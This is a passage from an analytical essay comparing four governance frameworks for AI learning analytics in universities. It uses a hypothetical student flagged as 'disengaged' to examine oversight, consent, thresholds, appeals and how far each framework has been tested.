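Institutional learning means reviewing the system once it is in use. The university would check whether students whose workload it cut went on to pass, whether tutors had started to accept explanations without reading them, and whether some groups had worse results. It would change or withdraw the system if necessary.

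Finally, protection of learner agency means judging a system by how it affects students' ability to manage their own learning, as well as by whether they finish their tasks. If the platform lightens Owen's workload whenever he falls behind, he may complete more courses without learning to plan his week. But an overloaded student may need relief before he can plan anything, so the university would have to look at how students manage once the help stops.

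The article also describes four levels of maturity:

| Level | What the university has in place | What it would mean for the "disengaged" label |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Informal use of AI to help with analysis | A tutor asks a language model what a drop in logins might mean |
| Documented | Records of the prompt, model and data | Staff can find out what produced Owen's label |
| Validated | Comparisons with human judgment and the definition of the construct, plus checks for different groups | Staff know how often people agree with the label, and for whom they agree less |
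| Governed | Policies on permitted uses, escalation, appeals and revision | The label may prompt a call but can't reduce his workload, and he can appeal |

When using these levels, a university should match the strength of governance to the educational consequences of the judgment it delegates. In the article's example of software that codes students' discussions, a responsible educator or researcher must review the codes before anyone uses them for high-stakes decisions. If the codes shape feedback, the university also monitors whether the feedback helped. The article stresses that not every use of AI should require heavy administration.

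This is a sensible principle, but the article doesn't say which level a particular consequence requires. Asking a model for possible reasons behind a drop in logins could reasonably stay at the initial level if nobody acts on the answer alone. Showing every tutor a "disengaged" label seems to call for validation. The workload cut would need governance as well, because Owen might want to appeal. Another university could put the label at the documented level and still claim to have followed the principle.

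Explanations are also hard to validate. At that level, staff compare the AI's output with human judgment, but teachers' ratings of motivation agree only weakly with what students report. If tutors tend to misread falling logins as lost motivation, a model that makes the same mistake would closely match their judgments. The university would do better to compare the explanations with what students say.

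### Is oversight permanent?

*From Prediction to Stewardship* claims that human oversight is a permanent part of educational judgment. If so, someone would have to oversee judgments about Owen even if the software became extremely accurate.

The evidence in the article doesn't establish this. It notes that current classroom systems mostly combine people and AI, but that could change. It also cites Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on overreliance, which gives reason to worry about how well oversight works but doesn't show that it is permanent. Elsewhere, the article says that the evidence does not yet justify delegating educational decisions to generative systems, which leaves open that better evidence might.

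A better test is to imagine that the platform no longer makes factual mistakes. It correctly counts Owen's quizzes and correctly records that he works nights when he enters this. A tutor who checks either fact does not make the record more accurate.

The decision about Owen's workload is different because, even with all the facts, someone has to choose between covering the whole course and giving him enough time to sleep. The answer depends on what he wants from the course and what the university requires for a pass. He can use more accurate predictions to see the likely downsides of each option, but not to determine which one he should want. Owen may have the strongest claim to decide, within the university's rules, and a tutor who approves a lighter workload on his behalf would still be leaving him out of the decision.

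A university could delegate much of this too. It could adopt a policy that any student who reports a new job may drop up to four exercises, after seeing which topics those exercises cover. Software could then carry out the student's choice without a tutor looking at each case. People would still have to decide what the policy allows and hear appeals from students it doesn't cover, such as one who cares for a sick parent.

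The claim that oversight is permanent is therefore convincing if it means that people must choose the aims, have the authority to change the rules and answer for the results, but much less so if it means that a person must review every output. The article's rule that governance should match consequences fits the first reading, since nobody needs to approve a correct count of missed quizzes.

A student may need to feel that a person has noticed him, however good the software gets, and Han's case for teacher control includes a similar concern about trust. That is a reason for the tutor to call Owen, which she could do without checking his label. A university that has her spend her time approving outputs might leave her less time to call.

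### Where the frameworks disagree

The table applies each framework to the four things the platform did. The entries are interpretations, since none of the frameworks discusses exactly this case.

| Output | Jisc | Kandikatla and Radeljić | Borchers and colleagues | *From Prediction to Stewardship* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Disengaged" | Allowed if staff validate the metric and Owen can normally see the label | A person monitors the labels | State who defined the label and who can change it | Validate it before tutors rely on it |
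| "Lost motivation" | Treat it as incomplete and combine it with other information | A person approves or monitors it | State the other plausible causes and what the log can't show | Show the uncertainty and the source |
| Message to the tutor | Allowed if she has a defined responsibility | She reviews the advice before acting | Examine which responses it makes easy or hard | Keep a record and say what she must question |
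| Automatic workload cut | Normally needs Owen's consent | Needs a staff member's approval or authority | The platform decides and nobody has a veto, but no ban follows | Needs a policy, a responsible reviewer and an appeal |

The frameworks conflict most over whose agreement is needed. If the tutor approves the cut but Owen objects, under Jisc's code the university should normally leave his workload unchanged. Under the risk matrix, the cut could go ahead because a member of staff has reviewed it, although the counsellor in the education example is supposed to discuss the decision with the student first. If Owen instead accepts the cut on his phone and no tutor sees it, that could satisfy Jisc's rule on consent but not the matrix's requirement for staff review.

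Both kinds of agreement can fail. The tutor may not know that Owen wants to take the next course, and Owen may not know that he needs the missing exercises to pass it. For a decision like this one, it would be safer for the tutor to explain the consequences and for Owen to decide. For a smaller change, such as moving a reminder from Monday to Tuesday, his agreement should be enough.

**Who sets the thresholds?** Suppose 40 students logged in fewer than two times last week and 120 logged in fewer than three times. If tutors can call 50 students, flagging those with fewer than two logins lets them call everyone flagged. Flagging those with fewer than three covers more students who may be in trouble, but leaves 70 flagged students without a call.

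Jisc lets each institution choose its metrics and the conditions for intervention after consulting staff and students. Student Voice AI's *Jisc* (2026), a software company's summary of separate Jisc advice, reports that Jisc advises universities to start with a pilot, collect feedback from both groups and refine the thresholds. This is the most practical advice in the four approaches, but it includes no rule for whose view prevails if students want fewer labels and tutors want more.

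Stewardship calls for institutional policies on when to escalate a case but offers no method for choosing that threshold. Borchers and colleagues would have a university identify who made the choice. Kandikatla and Radeljić don't discuss the cut-off for a student's risk label, and they let the people using their matrix set the boundaries between low, medium and high.

Leaders and front-line staff probably both need a say. FE News' *New Jisc framework helps leaders make the right decisions on AI adoption* describes a separate Jisc framework that distinguishes the AI decisions an institution's leaders should make from those they can leave to operational teams. Leaders consider questions such as how much risk to accept and who owns the use of AI. They could decide how many struggling students the university is prepared to miss, and tutors could then work out what limit this implies and whether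 they have time for the calls.

If each department set its own limit, one could label Owen "disengaged" while another saw nothing unusual in the same logins. Participants in Jisc's marking pilot raised a similar concern, warning that students could have unequal experiences if AI use varied across an institution without clear central guidance. Different courses may need different limits, but the university should be able to explain why.

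**What can Owen contest?** Jisc's code gives him the most specific protections. He can normally see his label, refuse a personal intervention and have inaccurate data corrected. But the code doesn't set out a procedure for challenging a conclusion drawn from accurate data, such as that he is disengaged because he logged in only once.

An appeal is part of stewardship at the governed level. The article doesn't specify whether Owen could appeal against the label, the explanation or only the action that followed, or who would hear his appeal. In the risk framework, a counsellor discusses the prediction with the student, but the student has no stated right to see or reject it. Borchers and colleagues distinguish being able to contest a decision from having authority over it. If Owen can appeal only after losing four exercises, the platform still made the original decision.

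To be useful, an appeal would have to cover the interpretation as well as the data. Owen should be able to say, "I did miss the quizzes, but I was in hospital," and have someone remove the conclusion about his motivation. Otherwise the next tutor may read it as fact.

**What evidence would justify more delegation?** None of the frameworks gives an error rate below which a university could stop reviewing an output. Jisc emphasizes validation and monitoring, which suggests what to measure. Kandikatla and Radeljić allow a university to adjust oversight as the system and its risks change, which could mean less review as well as more. But they don't require the university to test whether a reviewer catches errors or makes good outputs worse. They cite Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies and recommend training, regular reviews and enough authority to challenge the AI.

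Borchers and colleagues' five steps could show whether a decision has moved from Owen to the platform, but not whether it should have. *From Prediction to Stewardship* comes closer to answering that, because the evidence for its validated level includes comparisons with people and checks for different groups. Because it also claims that oversight is permanent, it is unclear what a university may do with a good result. The article doesn't say whether the university could, for example, have tutors check a smaller share of outputs while keeping someone responsible for the system.

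### Which of them has anyone tested?

No study described here shows that using any of the four frameworks leads to better decisions about students. Jisc's code has the strongest connection to practice because it comes with a service used by Northampton and, according to Jisc, six other universities, including Bournemouth, Salford and Suffolk. This shows that universities want the service. Testing the code would require finding out whether universities follow it and whether their students get better or fairer help than they otherwise would.

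Jisc's AI marking pilots, which involved staff and students from 38 UK colleges and universities, offer some indirect evidence. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reports early results showing that keeping a human in the loop was hard in practice. Participants found that methods such as parallel marking, where a person and the AI mark the same work, could help. Parallel marking keeps human judgment in the process but saves little time if the person has to mark everything. Marking is also easier to check than an explanation of why Owen stopped logging in.

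A more relevant trial may follow. Student Voice AI's *Jisc's 'human in the loop' pilot sharpens AI governance* (2026) reports that in June Jisc proposed a pilot on meaningful human oversight for 2026–27. Such a pilot could measure how long reviews take, what reviewers change and whether their changes are right.

Kandikatla and Radeljić apply their matrix to three illustrative scenarios based on other researchers' work, about loans, student performance and hospital appointments. They didn't try it out in banks, universities or hospitals. Borchers and colleagues apply their framework to the decision a learner makes when stuck on a problem in a tutoring program. They leave validation to future work, and suggest checking whether different people reach the same answers with the framework and whether those answers match how much control learners feel they have.

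Stewardship has been partly tested. *From Prediction to Stewardship* describes research in which language models adapted texts for readers with different knowledge, skills and goals. Researchers then used other software to measure features such as cohesion, vocabulary and sentence complexity, and compared the results with theories of reading. They therefore checked the outputs before treating them as suitable for students, as epistemic discipline requires. They didn't test the appeals, the policies or the effect of making a tutor responsible. The article calls for trials of the whole approach in real institutions, and acknowledges that many may lack the staff, infrastructure or trust for it.

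A university could first test any of these frameworks by giving ten tutors the same invented student record and asking each to use the framework to decide whether the platform may cut the student's workload. If the tutors split evenly, the framework isn't yet giving them a consistent rule. If they all agree, the university would still need to find out whether they are right, by offering some students the cut and others a call from a tutor, then comparing their exam results.
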